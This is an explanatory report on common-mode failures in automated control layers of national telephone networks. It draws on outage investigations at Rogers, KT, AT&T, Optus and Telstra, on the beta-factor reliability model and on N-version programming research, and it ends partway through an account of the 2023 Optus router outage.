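# Common-mode failures when one automated control layer runs critical infrastructure

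## How a national network is controlled and changed

A national telephone network consists of many thousands of machines, and its operator installs spare machines and cables so that one breakdown does not interrupt service. The operator runs all this equipment, including the spares, through a shared layer of software that configures the machines and steers traffic among them. Cloud platforms and air traffic systems work in much the same way. A mistake in the shared layer can disable a machine and its backup together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause.

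In July 2022 a failure of this kind at Rogers, a Canadian operator, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a study for Canada's telecommunications regulator. In February 2024 another, at AT&T Mobility, disconnected more than 125 million devices in the United States, according to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) from the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Operators have begun to use AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. Whether these agents make nationwide failure more or less likely depends a good deal on how networks already work.

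### One call, from phone to core

The FCC's *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020) traces an ordinary 4G call through most of the network's important parts. The phone sends the call by radio to a tower. Cables and several routers carry it from the tower to the packet core, a set of central systems that connect phones to the Internet, and then to the IP Multimedia Subsystem, which handles voice calls and most text messages and directs each call towards its destination. Web pages and other data go straight from the packet core to the Internet, so T-Mobile customers who could not make 4G or Wi-Fi calls during the outage could still browse the web.

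Before a phone can make or receive such a call, it has to register with the IP Multimedia Subsystem, which sets up a secure connection to the phone and records which machine last handled its calls. The system refreshes these registrations periodically. T-Mobile ran many copies of the registration system to provide regional and national backup. It sent emergency calls through a separate node because American rules require operators to carry them even from unregistered phones.

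The *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communication Providers*, first issued in 2024 by the UK regulator Ofcom, divides a network into four domains: the access network that reaches the customer, the backhaul that gathers traffic from many access sites, the core, and the points of interconnection with other networks. The access network often has single points of failure, partly because duplication there is expensive, but a broken mast affects only the people near it. The core sits at what Ofcom calls a "small number of sites", and every customer depends on its functions, which operators duplicate carefully. These functions include registration, the subscriber databases and the IP core, a backbone of large routers that carries traffic between all the other parts of the network.

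Backups in separate places can still depend on the same network. Rogers ran its mobile and home Internet services over a single IP core. Its mobile systems had physical and logical backups in each region, but all of them depended on the IP core. Xona Partners did not consider the shared core a design flaw. Many large operators have made the same choice, which trades some resilience for lower cost.

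### Traffic, control and repair

Most of what moves through this equipment is traffic such as voices, messages and web pages. The control layer is the software and protocols that set the configuration of many devices at once and the path the traffic takes. The management network is the connections engineers use to reach the equipment to inspect and repair it. Engineers call a layer of this kind a "plane", and Ofcom (2024), in slides for a workshop on resilience, lists the control plane and the management plane as separate areas.

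The control layer can move traffic away from a cut cable, but when the control layer itself goes wrong, the network may carry nothing in any region, even with every cable and machine in working order. If the management network uses the same paths as the traffic, engineers lose their means of repair along with the service. In 2020 T-Mobile engineers shut down a link by remote command and saw almost immediately that they had misdiagnosed the problem, but they couldn't restore the link remotely because the tools for doing so relied on the paths they had just disabled. An hour passed before they could correct the mistake on site.

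In a conventional network, each router runs its own copy of the control software. Software-defined networking moves much of this work into central controllers. The IRTF, a research body for Internet technology, describes the basic step as separating control from data forwarding, which lets engineers develop each faster. With a central controller, a single mistake can also spread quickly to many devices.

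### How routers find a path

A router receives packets, the small units into which networks divide voice and data, and forwards each one towards its destination. It uses a table that lists the next router for each range of addresses. Nobody could keep these tables current by hand in a large network, so routers build them by exchanging messages under a set of rules called a routing protocol, and rebuild them whenever a link breaks.

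Operators commonly use Open Shortest Path First (OSPF) inside their own networks. Each router sends its neighbours a description of its own links, the neighbours pass copies on, and soon all the routers hold the same map. Each link has a numerical weight, and each router computes the route with the lowest total. The FCC's example is a journey from Seattle to Miami. Suppose the link from Seattle to Los Angeles has a weight of 10 and the link from Los Angeles to Miami a weight of 20, while the three links from Seattle through Denver and New York to Miami have a weight of 15 each. (These numbers are invented.) The route through Los Angeles totals 30 and the other 45, so traffic goes through Los Angeles. If the link from Seattle to Los Angeles fails, the routers recompute and send the traffic through Denver and New York without any human decision.

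Engineers steer traffic by choosing link weights. T-Mobile planned to give high weights to the links of a new standby router so that it would carry traffic only if something else failed. During that work, its staff set the wrong weights on the links of another router, which could not handle the signalling traffic for calls. The error became harmful when a fibre link failed and the protocol, working as designed, sent traffic to that router.

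Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. The complete list of routes for the Internet is far longer than the list any one operator needs for its own equipment, so routers at the edge of a network hold many routes that the routers inside it should never receive. When a router copies routes from BGP into OSPF, a route filter, which is a table of rules in the router's configuration, determines which ones go through. Without the filter, the router may copy the whole list, and OSPF then distributes it to every router in its reach. Rogers staff deleted such a filter in July 2022, and the company's core equipment began to fail within two minutes.

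### One change, from request to rollback

Engineers change working networks all the time, to add capacity or replace old software, and customers seldom notice. An exception came in September 2025, when Nokia, a contractor for the Australian operator Optus, was upgrading eighteen of its firewalls, machines that screen traffic for security. Fifteen upgrades succeeded. During work on the sixteenth, about three quarters of emergency calls from several states and territories failed for almost 14 hours, while ordinary calls moved to another path automatically. The damage was much narrower than at Rogers or AT&T, but an independent review by Kerry Schott reconstructed the change in unusual detail, and TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* describes the change step by step.

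Work of this kind begins with a change request. In the request for this firewall upgrade, Optus told Nokia to lock a gateway, which takes it out of service, but did not clearly tell Nokia to divert the traffic first. None of the six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall had involved a lock. For this one, an Optus engineer had chosen to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution".

Someone then selects or writes a method of procedure, the exact list of steps. Nokia selected one from 2022 that did not automatically include a diversion, although a newer version had been used at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three colleagues reviewed the choice, and none noticed the missing step.

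The risk rating determines how much further scrutiny a change receives. Nokia rated this one "no impact", so it went through neither a deeper engineering review nor the Change Advisory Board, the senior panel that examines dangerous changes. Rogers had a similar problem in 2022. Its formula lowered the risk rating of a change when earlier phases of the same project had succeeded, and the resulting "low" rating exempted the change from laboratory testing.

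In a laboratory test, engineers run the new configuration on equipment that imitates the live network. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement...* (2024) recommends imitating the load as well as the network before first using the configuration in the field. According to Xona Partners, it is difficult to reproduce the live network faithfully and to simulate a large enough range of faults. A laboratory with a handful of phones will not reveal a fault that appears only with millions of them.

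Engineers apply the change in a maintenance window, usually a few hours at night when traffic is light. The Optus gateway went out of service shortly after midnight, an AT&T employee connected the faulty equipment at 2:42 a.m., and Rogers staff deleted their filter at 4:43 a.m. Light traffic limits the immediate harm, but few customers are awake to report a failure. Five customers told Optus that they could not reach the emergency number, the first at 10:13 a.m.

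Engineers check the network after a change. At Optus, alerts appeared within minutes of the start of work on the upgrade. Nokia's engineers took them for a side effect of the upgrade, and Optus asked whether the alerts and the upgrade were connected but did not investigate. The engineers who carried out the check missed a rising rate of failed calls. Monitoring of emergency calls used national totals, which hid a failure confined to some states.

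If something is wrong, engineers roll the change back, restoring the earlier configuration. The FCC recommends including a written back-out plan in the procedure. Some routers also restore the old configuration automatically after a set time if the engineer loses access before confirming the change. To roll back, engineers must know which change to reverse, and Rogers had made several in the same night. Rollback also doesn't always end the outage at once. Optus calls recovered within minutes once Nokia unlocked the gateway, whereas AT&T reversed its change in about two hours but needed at least twelve to restore full service.

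Schott counted at least ten mistakes at Optus and Nokia and attributed them to carelessness and poor adherence to procedure. Lorin Hochstein disputes this explanation in *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (Surfing Complexity, 2025). Hochstein points out that the engineer on duty correctly carried out a procedure that colleagues had selected and reviewed, and that Schott never established why their decisions had seemed reasonable at the time. Hochstein slightly overstates the case in arguing that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow the process, since some engineers missed the meetings where they were supposed to assess the work. But the objection is right about the reviews, because three people examined the same document with the same omission, which is a much weaker safeguard than three independent checks.

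### Where automation enters

Software can write a change, carry it out, spread its effects or react to them.

A person can write a new network configuration by hand, a script can generate one from a template, and a language model can produce one from a request in plain English. Applying the configuration to live equipment is a separate step. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two steps because an operator may let a system draft a change without letting it apply one. The opposite arrangement, in which a person writes the file and a script pushes it to many routers, is older and simpler. Rogers added automation to its change process after 2022. Xona Partners approved, but advised the company to keep auditing the tools in case they caused outages themselves.

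Routing protocols spread the effects of a local fault or error across the network. OSPF reports a broken link to every router on its network map, and it distributes a mistaken route just as efficiently. At AT&T, a single element was misconfigured, and other equipment passed on the error.

Reactions come from several kinds of software. Protective automation disconnects or restricts equipment when it detects abnormal conditions. AT&T's network, for example, went into "protect mode" and disconnected every device three minutes after the change. The rerouting that saved ordinary calls at Optus was also an automatic reaction. Phones also react to losing service by trying to register again, and when millions do so at once, the registration surge overloads the network.

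In each of these outages, people made the configuration mistake and software then made the outage national, so "caused by automation" is a description to use with care. Staff at Rogers deleted the filter, and routing protocols carried the effects to the core. An AT&T employee connected the misconfigured element, and software turned that mistake into a national outage. At T-Mobile, staff had set the wrong weights, a fibre link then failed, and a software error in the registration system helped turn a problem in Atlanta into a national one.

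Some systems would combine several of these roles. Ofcom warns that machine learning that analyses a network's performance and then changes the network could cause serious outages if it goes wrong. Such a system reacts to the network's performance, writes changes and carries them out in one loop. An AI agent with permission to apply its own changes would take the place of the Rogers or AT&T employee at the start of the sequence. The routing protocols and protective automation behind it would respond to its mistakes as they do to a person's.

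## What makes a failure common-mode

In a common-mode failure, several components fail from one shared cause. Suppose two cables connect a town to the national network, and either could carry all the town's traffic. If both lie in the same trench, a digger can cut them at the same time.

A single point of failure is a part with no backup, such as the only cable to a town. Engineers can usually find one by looking at a diagram of the network. If the town had two cables in the same trench, one accident could cut both, but the diagram would look safe because network diagrams seldom show trenches.

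In a cascade, the failure of one part overloads the next. If two cables each run at 60% of capacity and one breaks, the other has to carry 120%, and its equipment may fail as well. Spare capacity would prevent this, but it wouldn't help if one digger cut both cables. A coincidence has two separate causes, such as two diggers on different roads on the same afternoon.

One way to tell a common-mode failure from a cascade is to ask whether the backup would have failed even if the first part had kept working. If a digger cuts both a main cable and its backup, the failure is common-mode, because the digger would have cut the backup anyway. If the backup fails because it was overloaded when the main cable went down, the failure is a cascade, since the backup would have survived had the main cable kept working.

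Whether a failure is common-mode can depend on how closely one examines the system. The shared IP core was a single point of failure for Rogers' mobile network. But the core consisted of many machines, and the deletion of one filter disabled them together, so for those machines the failure was common-mode.

### What a backup is worth

Let p be the probability that a unit is out of order when someone needs it. If two units fail independently, the probability that both are out of order is p × p, which is one in a million when p = 0.001.

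Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s because this sum was far too optimistic. The model divides each unit's failures into two groups. A fraction β, the common-cause fraction, comes from causes that disable both units, and the rest affects one unit alone. Both units are therefore out of order either when a shared cause strikes, with probability βp, or when each happens to fail by itself, with probability ((1−β)p)². Adding the two gives

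P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0001 to the probability that both units are down, and separate causes contribute 0.00000081. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the probability for independent units. Shared causes account for more than 99% of the occasions when both units are down, although they cause only a tenth of each unit's failures.

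| Common-cause fraction β | Chance that both units are down, with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 1 in 1,000 |

Buying more or better equipment reduces the risk of common-mode failure surprisingly little. A third unit would reduce the risk of losing every unit to one in a billion if all three were independent, but with β = 0.1 the risk stays at about 1 in 10,000, because the basic model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. Making each unit in a pair ten times more reliable divides the risk by about ten, instead of the hundred expected if they were independent. Reducing β usually works better, for example by laying the cables in separate trenches or by never changing both units on the same night.

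The model's weak point is β, which engineers estimate from records of past failures that contain few double failures. β also varies with the cause of failure, even within one machine. It may be close to zero for worn-out fans and close to one for a bad configuration that a script sends to both units. More elaborate versions of the model allow for causes that disable two units out of three. The value of 0.1 used here is only illustrative, since nobody has measured β for national telephone networks.

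### Programs that different people wrote

Two copies of the same program contain the same bugs, so the same input will make both fail. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system votes on their outputs. Early calculations of its reliability commonly assumed that the versions would fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and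 Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 130 inputs with multiple failures, and the difference is far too large to be luck.

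Some of the students had independently made the same mistake about awkward geometry, such as the angle formed by three points in a straight line. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later found that different mistakes could also cause failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were hard to handle correctly.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the mathematics of this in 1985. In their model, θ is the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and p is the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a double failure is p² plus the variance of θ. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and the chance of a double failure is greater than p². If 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of them, and no program fails on the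 others, then p is 0.001 and the chance that two programs fail together is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This is the same result that β = 0.1 gives, even though the two programs share no code or authors.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had pioneered N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, was among those who objected that the experiment was a poor test of the method. The programmers were students, the program was small, the acceptance tests were light, and the project lacked the strict development rules that the method's supporters recommended. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never called the method worthless. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that, even with failures as correlated as those in the experiment, three versions that vote should be much more reliable than one good version.

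These positions are compatible. Separately written programs can be a useful backup, but designers can't multiply their failure probabilities without evidence that the failures are independent. The experiment gives no value of β for the software in a modern telephone network, where the programs are larger and professionals test them for longer. Researchers now ask a similar question about AI models.

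### The wrong date at Telstra

On 8 July 2026 the mobile network of Telstra, an Australian operator, failed in much of the country because its machines had the year set to 2006. At its worst, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions. Telstra had time servers in Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, with Perth thousands of kilometres from the other two, and it told a Senate committee that a lack of geographic redundancy had not caused the outage. The claim is largely fair, because the distance protected the three sites from being lost to the same fire or flood but could not prevent them all from receiving the same wrong date.

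Machines in a network get the time from one another through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A reference clock, such as an atomic clock or a GPS receiver, is stratum 0. A server that reads this clock directly is stratum 1, one that reads a stratum 1 server is stratum 2, and so on. A machine with several good sources tends to use the one with the lowest stratum number. This arrangement is cheap, but UTS's *A timing glitch was behind Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026) points out that an error in a stratum 1 server can spread to all the servers below it.

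Telstra's original design guarded against common-mode failure quite well. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned and released in August, describes how the network gradually lost that protection. In 2010, three stratum 1 sources at Australia's National Measurement Institute supplied time to stratum 2 servers in Sydney and Melbourne, which supplied it to stratum 3 servers in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Each stratum 3 server could use either stratum 2 server.

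In 2020 Telstra replaced the hardware. The new equipment could not pass time from a stratum 2 server to a stratum 3 server in the same chassis, so the stratum 3 servers in Sydney and Melbourne each lost one of their two sources. Telstra also began letting servers select any time source they could find, including machines meant to be their clients. The new chassis came with a GPS card, which engineers could switch to by hand if other sources failed.

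The card had a known defect. GPS satellites broadcast the date as a count of weeks in ten binary digits, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. A receiver has to work out which 1,024-week period it is in, and without an update this model of card would eventually identify the wrong one. *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the critical date for the card as 18 September 2022. TelSoc reports that Telstra received a supplier's notice about the problem in 2022 and a reminder in January 2026. Telstra had judged the update unnecessary because the card was not the server's main source of time.

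By the time of the reminder, that was no longer true. In October 2025 the Melbourne stratum 3 server was losing contact with its source in Sydney several times a day. Engineers fixed this by connecting the server to its GPS card, which made it a stratum 1 server. They did not record the change properly, and nobody reconsidered the decision about the update.

They also missed a warning. While the connections were lost, the server reported stratum 5, which meant it was getting the time from a stratum 4 machine further down the tree. Engineers call this a timing loop. If A gets the time from B, B from C and C from A, all three will show the same time without any of them getting it from a real clock.

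On the night of the outage, technicians replaced the Melbourne chassis to repair a power supply. Technology Audit Partners puts its return to service at 2:50 a.m., while Telstra had told the Senate that the disruption began at 3:38. When the card started up, it calculated a date exactly 1,024 weeks in the past, in November 2006. The server passed that date on as a stratum 1 source. The repair work had also switched off Melbourne's stratum 2 server, Sydney's intended time source.

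NTP compares sources and looks for agreement, so the other machines should have outvoted one bad clock. But because of the loops, the sources were partly repeating one another. As the wrong date spread, a majority of them agreed on 2006, and the equipment that relied on them accepted it. Voting failed because the sources' errors were not independent, which is much the same reason it failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

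Security certificates have a start date, so a system whose clock is wrongly set to 2006 rejects a recent certificate as not yet valid, and phones failed to register. From about 4 a.m., the packet-core machines that track phones began to reset, and the remaining ones could not handle both normal traffic and all the phones trying to reconnect. Telstra noticed the first problems at 4:20 but did not isolate the Melbourne server until 7:11. Most customers with monthly contracts had service again by 12:12 p.m., but engineers were still clearing corrupted records on 11 July. About 30,000 blocks of Internet addresses had the wrong date, and phones that tried to use them could not connect even when the network had capacity.

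During the outage, 58,835 calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, got through. Another 604 failed and led to welfare checks. Of those callers, 172 later connected through the Optus or TPG networks, which can carry emergency calls for another operator's customers. Telstra passed 144 cases to the police because it could not reach the caller. No one reported harm as a result.

In July, Telstra told senators that either the software update or proper documentation of the October change might have prevented the outage. The August findings support this but also identify earlier problems. A correct update would have removed this wrong date but not the loops, which could have spread another one. Technology Audit Partners found no sign that the staff who redesigned the system in 2020 knew of this risk. Telstra rated the chassis replacement at its highest level of risk, yet local staff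 approved it, and nobody checked afterwards that the server was giving the right time.

Technology Audit Partners uses the term "sovereign functions" for services that a whole network shares, such as time, the routing protocols OSPF and BGP, firewalls and software licensing. It argues that neither backups alone nor dividing the network by geography protects these functions. It notes that Telstra's own term is "Common Failure Mode functions". Telstra had not included time in that category. In *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*, Telstra accepts the findings and reports that it has moved its mobile services to a different timing system at all three sites.

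Telstra's outage fits the definition of a common-mode failure, with two qualifications. One wrong date made equipment in different cities fail, without any machine having to overload another. First, though, the error passed from one time server to the next, so the Sydney and Perth servers would probably have kept the right time if Melbourne's had. Second, after some machines in the packet core reset, the rest were overloaded in an ordinary cascade. Extra capacity in the core might have reduced the cascade, but it would not have corrected the date.

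### One supplier, many operators

Parts can fail from the same cause even when they belong to different companies. On 6 December 2018, about 32 million people lost mobile data on the network of O2, a British operator, which other brands also used. On the same day, SoftBank in Japan lost service on about 30 million lines for more than four hours. The two companies had separate networks and staff, but both had bought equipment from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson.

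Ericsson traced the 2018 failure to an expired certificate in two versions of the software for its SGSN-MME, which does the same job as the machines that reset at Telstra. The clocks were correct this time, whereas at Telstra a wrong date had made valid certificates look invalid. Every machine with the affected software therefore reached the certificate's expiry time at the same moment. SoftBank reported that all its Ericsson machines of this type failed, in both Tokyo and Osaka, and that operators in 11 other countries had the same problem at almost the same time.

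In the beta-factor model, β for this fault was essentially one. A second site did not help, and neither did experience with the software, which SoftBank had already been using for nine months. SoftBank's engineers restored service by returning to an older version. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault unless someone had set the test machines' clocks forward.

O2's British competitors kept working, so the variety of equipment used by the country's operators gave it some protection. An individual operator would have had difficulty seeing the wider risk, because its engineers could list every machine they owned and still not know which foreign networks would fail on the same day.

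### Nine outages in six days

Failures that happen close together do not always have a common cause. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, the American air traffic system, Workday, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency, Apple and Marriott all had outages. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects what each organisation or the press said about the cause. At Workday, which runs payroll systems, a disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to live databases. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The air traffic outage, which grounded flights nationwide on 13 November, seems to have begun with a new router. There was no useful explanation for the outages at Anthropic, United and Marriott.

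These accounts have little in common, except that several involve a change. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a July fix, which combined with a surge of traffic while nearly 14% of capacity was already offline. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. The defect may well have caused a common-mode failure inside Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why a payroll company failed the next day.

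Several large outages can also fall in the same week by chance. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) describes a week in which Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received 6.4 million American reports, four times the usual number. Nearly 3.9 million of them were about Microsoft. Downdetector counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 American reports in a day. It normally sees slightly more than one a week, but that week it saw four. Mark Giles, who directs research at Downdetector's parent company, called the timing "a bit of a coincidence". If large outages arrived independently at an average of 1.2 a week, chance alone would produce a week with four or more once or twice a year.

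The rival explanation is that a rush to repair security flaws caused the outages. They followed what security specialists called "Black October", when researchers, many using AI tools, disclosed an unusual number of serious vulnerabilities. In Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), Senator Mark Warner argues that the pressure to fix these flaws had strained systems that were not built for so many changes. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, also blamed security patching for the banks' recent trouble. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same.

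This could make the outages more likely to coincide, but they would still not be one common-mode failure, because no single patch or shared machine disabled them all. In Eckhardt and Lee's calculation, two separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, unrelated organisations could fail together because some weeks bring more hurried changes than others. Downdetector's figures can't rule this out, since they record complaints without identifying causes. On the Tuesday, it flagged problems at 67 American services, compared with 16 on a typical day.

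The evidence for the patching explanation is thin so far. Hochstein found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching in only one of the nine cases, the NSA's. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", which could describe almost any change to a computer system. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), several analysts find the official account plausible, but Vasant Dhar of New York University objects that nobody has fully explained anything. Coincidence remains the better-supported explanation for the cluster, though a busy month of repairs may have contributed.

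## How one change stops a whole national network

The outages of November 2026 had little in common, but four earlier failures of national telephone networks were much more alike. All four began with routine maintenance. At Rogers in Canada and KT in South Korea, a routing error spread until it disabled the network. At AT&T in the United States and Optus in Australia, automatic safeguards responded to an error by disconnecting equipment nationwide.

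### The deleted filter at Rogers

In July 2022 Rogers was upgrading its IP core in seven phases, and the first five had gone well. The sixth changed the distribution routers, which connect the networks that reach customers to the core. Rogers wanted these routers to announce the addresses of some of its mobile name servers, which translate web addresses into numbers, directly in the routing protocol OSPF. An existing filter controlled how the old name-server addresses passed into OSPF from another routing protocol, BGP. Xona Partners found that staff deleted this filter while tidying up the configuration.

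Only this filter had stopped the standard configuration of Rogers' distribution routers from passing BGP routes for the whole Internet into OSPF. Within 15 minutes after the filter was deleted, the routes exceeded the memory of every core router, and customers across Canada lost mobile, home Internet and business services.

Spare core routers did not help because OSPF delivered the same routes to all of them. Rogers bought all its distribution routers from one manufacturer and all its core routers from another. Splitting manufacturers by layer provides no backup, because traffic has to pass through both layers.

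Xona Partners concluded that limiting the number of routes each core router accepted could have prevented the failure. Rogers could also have capped the number of BGP routes that a distribution router passed into OSPF. Both precautions were standard in the industry because operators had been making this kind of mistake for years.

Rogers might have caught the error sooner if its risk formula had not lowered the project's rating after earlier changes succeeded. The formula rated the first change in the series "high", later ones "medium", and the one that deleted the filter "low", so that change needed neither senior staff approval nor a laboratory test. Xona Partners objected that any change to the way BGP routes enter OSPF in a core network is high-risk and needs testing first.

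Five successes are weak evidence even when the changes are alike. A type of change that goes wrong one time in ten will succeed five times in a row 59% of the time. The phases at Rogers also involved different work, so the first five were little evidence of how the sixth would go. And a record of success can lower the estimated chance of a mistake but not the damage it would do, which in this case could extend to every customer.

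Repair was slow largely because Rogers' management network ran over the IP core, so engineers lost it when the core failed. The network operations centre had no backup connection through another company. Most employees relied on Rogers for their own phones and Internet, which made it hard to assemble a team. Staff took more than two hours to reach the centre. Nearly five hours passed before Rogers sent SIM cards from competing operators to its remote sites so that people there could talk to one another.

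Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Technicians had to travel to the routers to work on them, and at first they had no error logs. They concentrated on the core routers because those were crashing, but the fault was in the distribution routers. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the incident team suspected two of them. At 6 a.m. the chief technology officer was warning competitors about possible cyberattacks.

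Engineers then restored the network region by region, starting with central and eastern Canada. Some customers had service by 8:32 p.m., and the outage ended at 7 a.m. on 9 July, 26 hours after it began. This account depends heavily on what Rogers told Xona Partners, and the public version of the study blacks out many technical details.

Rogers has since added route limits and built a separate management network. It also decided to build a second IP core so that mobile and fixed services would no longer share one. Xona Partners supported the idea but noted that it assumes Rogers will not make upgrades that affect both cores in the same way at the same time. In the beta-factor model, a second core reduces β only if engineers also change the two cores separately.

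### A missing word in Busan

KT had made a very similar mistake nine months earlier, on 25 October 2021. A contractor's staff were replacing a router for business customers in Busan, South Korea, using a prepared script of commands. According to Cha's *89-Minute KT Communication Disruption*, the country's science ministry found that the script was missing the word "exit" at one point.

Engineers configure this type of router section by section, and the "exit" command closes a section. The script never closed the section for IS-IS, an internal routing protocol much like OSPF, so the router sent BGP routes out through IS-IS. IS-IS normally carried about 10,000 routes in KT's network, and it now received tens of thousands more.

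The wrong routes spread from Busan to Seoul and then to the rest of the country, as Park reports in *Omission of 'exit' command caused nationwide KT crash*. This took less than a minute, according to Daum's *Ministry finds KT worker's input of incorrect command as cause* (2021). KT had about 17 million mobile and 9.4 million broadband subscribers at the time, though the ministry did not publish how many lost service.

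The ministry found no safeguard that would have stopped the wrong routes from spreading. However, Cha and Koo report in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Emergency Briefing on KT Communication Outage* that KT said it already had a function to contain routing errors, though only in its core and relay networks, and promised to extend it to the edge. If KT was right, the function did not contain an error that came in from the edge.

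KT carried telephone calls and television on networks separate from its Internet service, but these had trouble too. Kim's *Subcontracted employee's mistake caused network outage* (2021) describes how people turned to calls and text messages when the Internet went down, and how many television customers restarted their equipment. This part of the failure was a cascade, because the telephone and television networks would have kept working if the Internet service had.

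KT noticed the outage at 11:20 a.m., four minutes after it began, and at first suspected an attack that was flooding the network with traffic. At 11:44 it correctly identified a routing error. In Cha's question-and-answer report *KT Outsourcing A-Class Facility Management*, an official explains that typing the missing word would no longer have helped, because the wrong routes were already in routers throughout the country. Engineers isolated the Busan router and then cleaned up the regional routers one by one, finishing at 12:45 p.m.

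The ministry mainly blamed poor supervision. KT had approved the work for between 1 and 6 a.m. the next day, but its manager and the contractor agreed to do it in the daytime because, an official said, nobody likes working at night. The manager was away on other business when the work began.

The timing mattered, because an 89-minute outage that began at 1 a.m. would have ended before most customers woke up. But the error would have spread just as far, and a manager in the room might well have missed it, since KT employees had already checked the script twice by eye. The lack of any technical barrier seems to better explain why the failure was national. The ministry proposed simulating changes in advance and capping the number of routes a router may update at once. Xona Partners later recommended similar measures in Canada.

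### Protect mode at AT&T

AT&T's network had a safeguard against errors, and that safeguard caused most of the damage. In February 2024, an employee configured new equipment meant to add capacity and functions to the network, but did not follow the company's design procedure. It required a colleague to review the configuration, and nobody did. A second employee then connected the equipment to the live network.

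The next equipment in line should have contained the error but lacked the necessary controls, so it passed the faulty traffic on. AT&T had designed its network to enter protect mode in such a situation so that a fault in one system wouldn't damage others. At 2:45 a.m., protect mode cut the towers and switches off from the systems that process voice calls and 5G data. According to the FCC, the outage disconnected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911.

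Much of the network still worked. For example, AT&T's 4G equipment could broadcast public emergency warnings throughout the outage, and the company received the first warning from the federal alert system at 2:56 a.m. Most of the outage occurred after engineers had removed the faulty equipment, while the company was trying to reconnect everyone.

The FCC blamed the size and length of the outage on a series of missing or inadequate safeguards.

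| Stage | What the FCC found lacking |
|---|---|
| Before installation | A colleague's review of the configuration |
| | Laboratory tests that could reveal the error or its effect on the wider network |
| | A control to stop staff from loading a change without approval |
| After installation | A test good enough to detect the fault quickly |
| As the error spread | Controls on the neighbouring equipment to contain it |
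| During recovery | Registration systems with enough capacity for a mass return |
| | Preparation for the congestion after protect mode |

Controls on the neighbouring equipment are the most valuable of these safeguards because they would have worked no matter who made or missed the mistake. The FCC states without qualification that they would have prevented the outage, and within 48 hours AT&T had scanned its network for equipment that lacked these controls and added them. The FCC also believes that a proper review should have stopped the change, but two checks at KT missed an error in a short script, and three colleagues at Optus later approved a procedure with a missing step. Engineers testing the change after installation would have had three minutes to find the fault before the network shut down.

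The FCC did not explain why protect mode disconnected the whole country instead of only the part of the network near the faulty equipment, and it did not estimate what would have happened without protect mode. The error might have damaged systems that take longer to repair, so the shutdown may have been the lesser harm. The shutdown was still a common-mode failure because one automatic reaction disabled the main equipment and its backups together.

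### Ninety routers at Optus

At 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, about 90 Optus routers across Australia disconnected themselves from the core of the company's network. The failure began in North America, where Singtel, Optus's Singaporean owner, was upgrading software at an Internet exchange, a place where networks pass traffic to one another.

Optus normally received routes through a particular link at the exchange. While that link was out of service, Optus received them through another Singtel router with a different configuration. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* describes how the changed routing information passed through several layers of the Optus network. It eventually exceeded a limit on the provider edge routers, which sit between the core and the equipment that serves customers. Routers that exceeded this limit isolated themselves to avoid overload.

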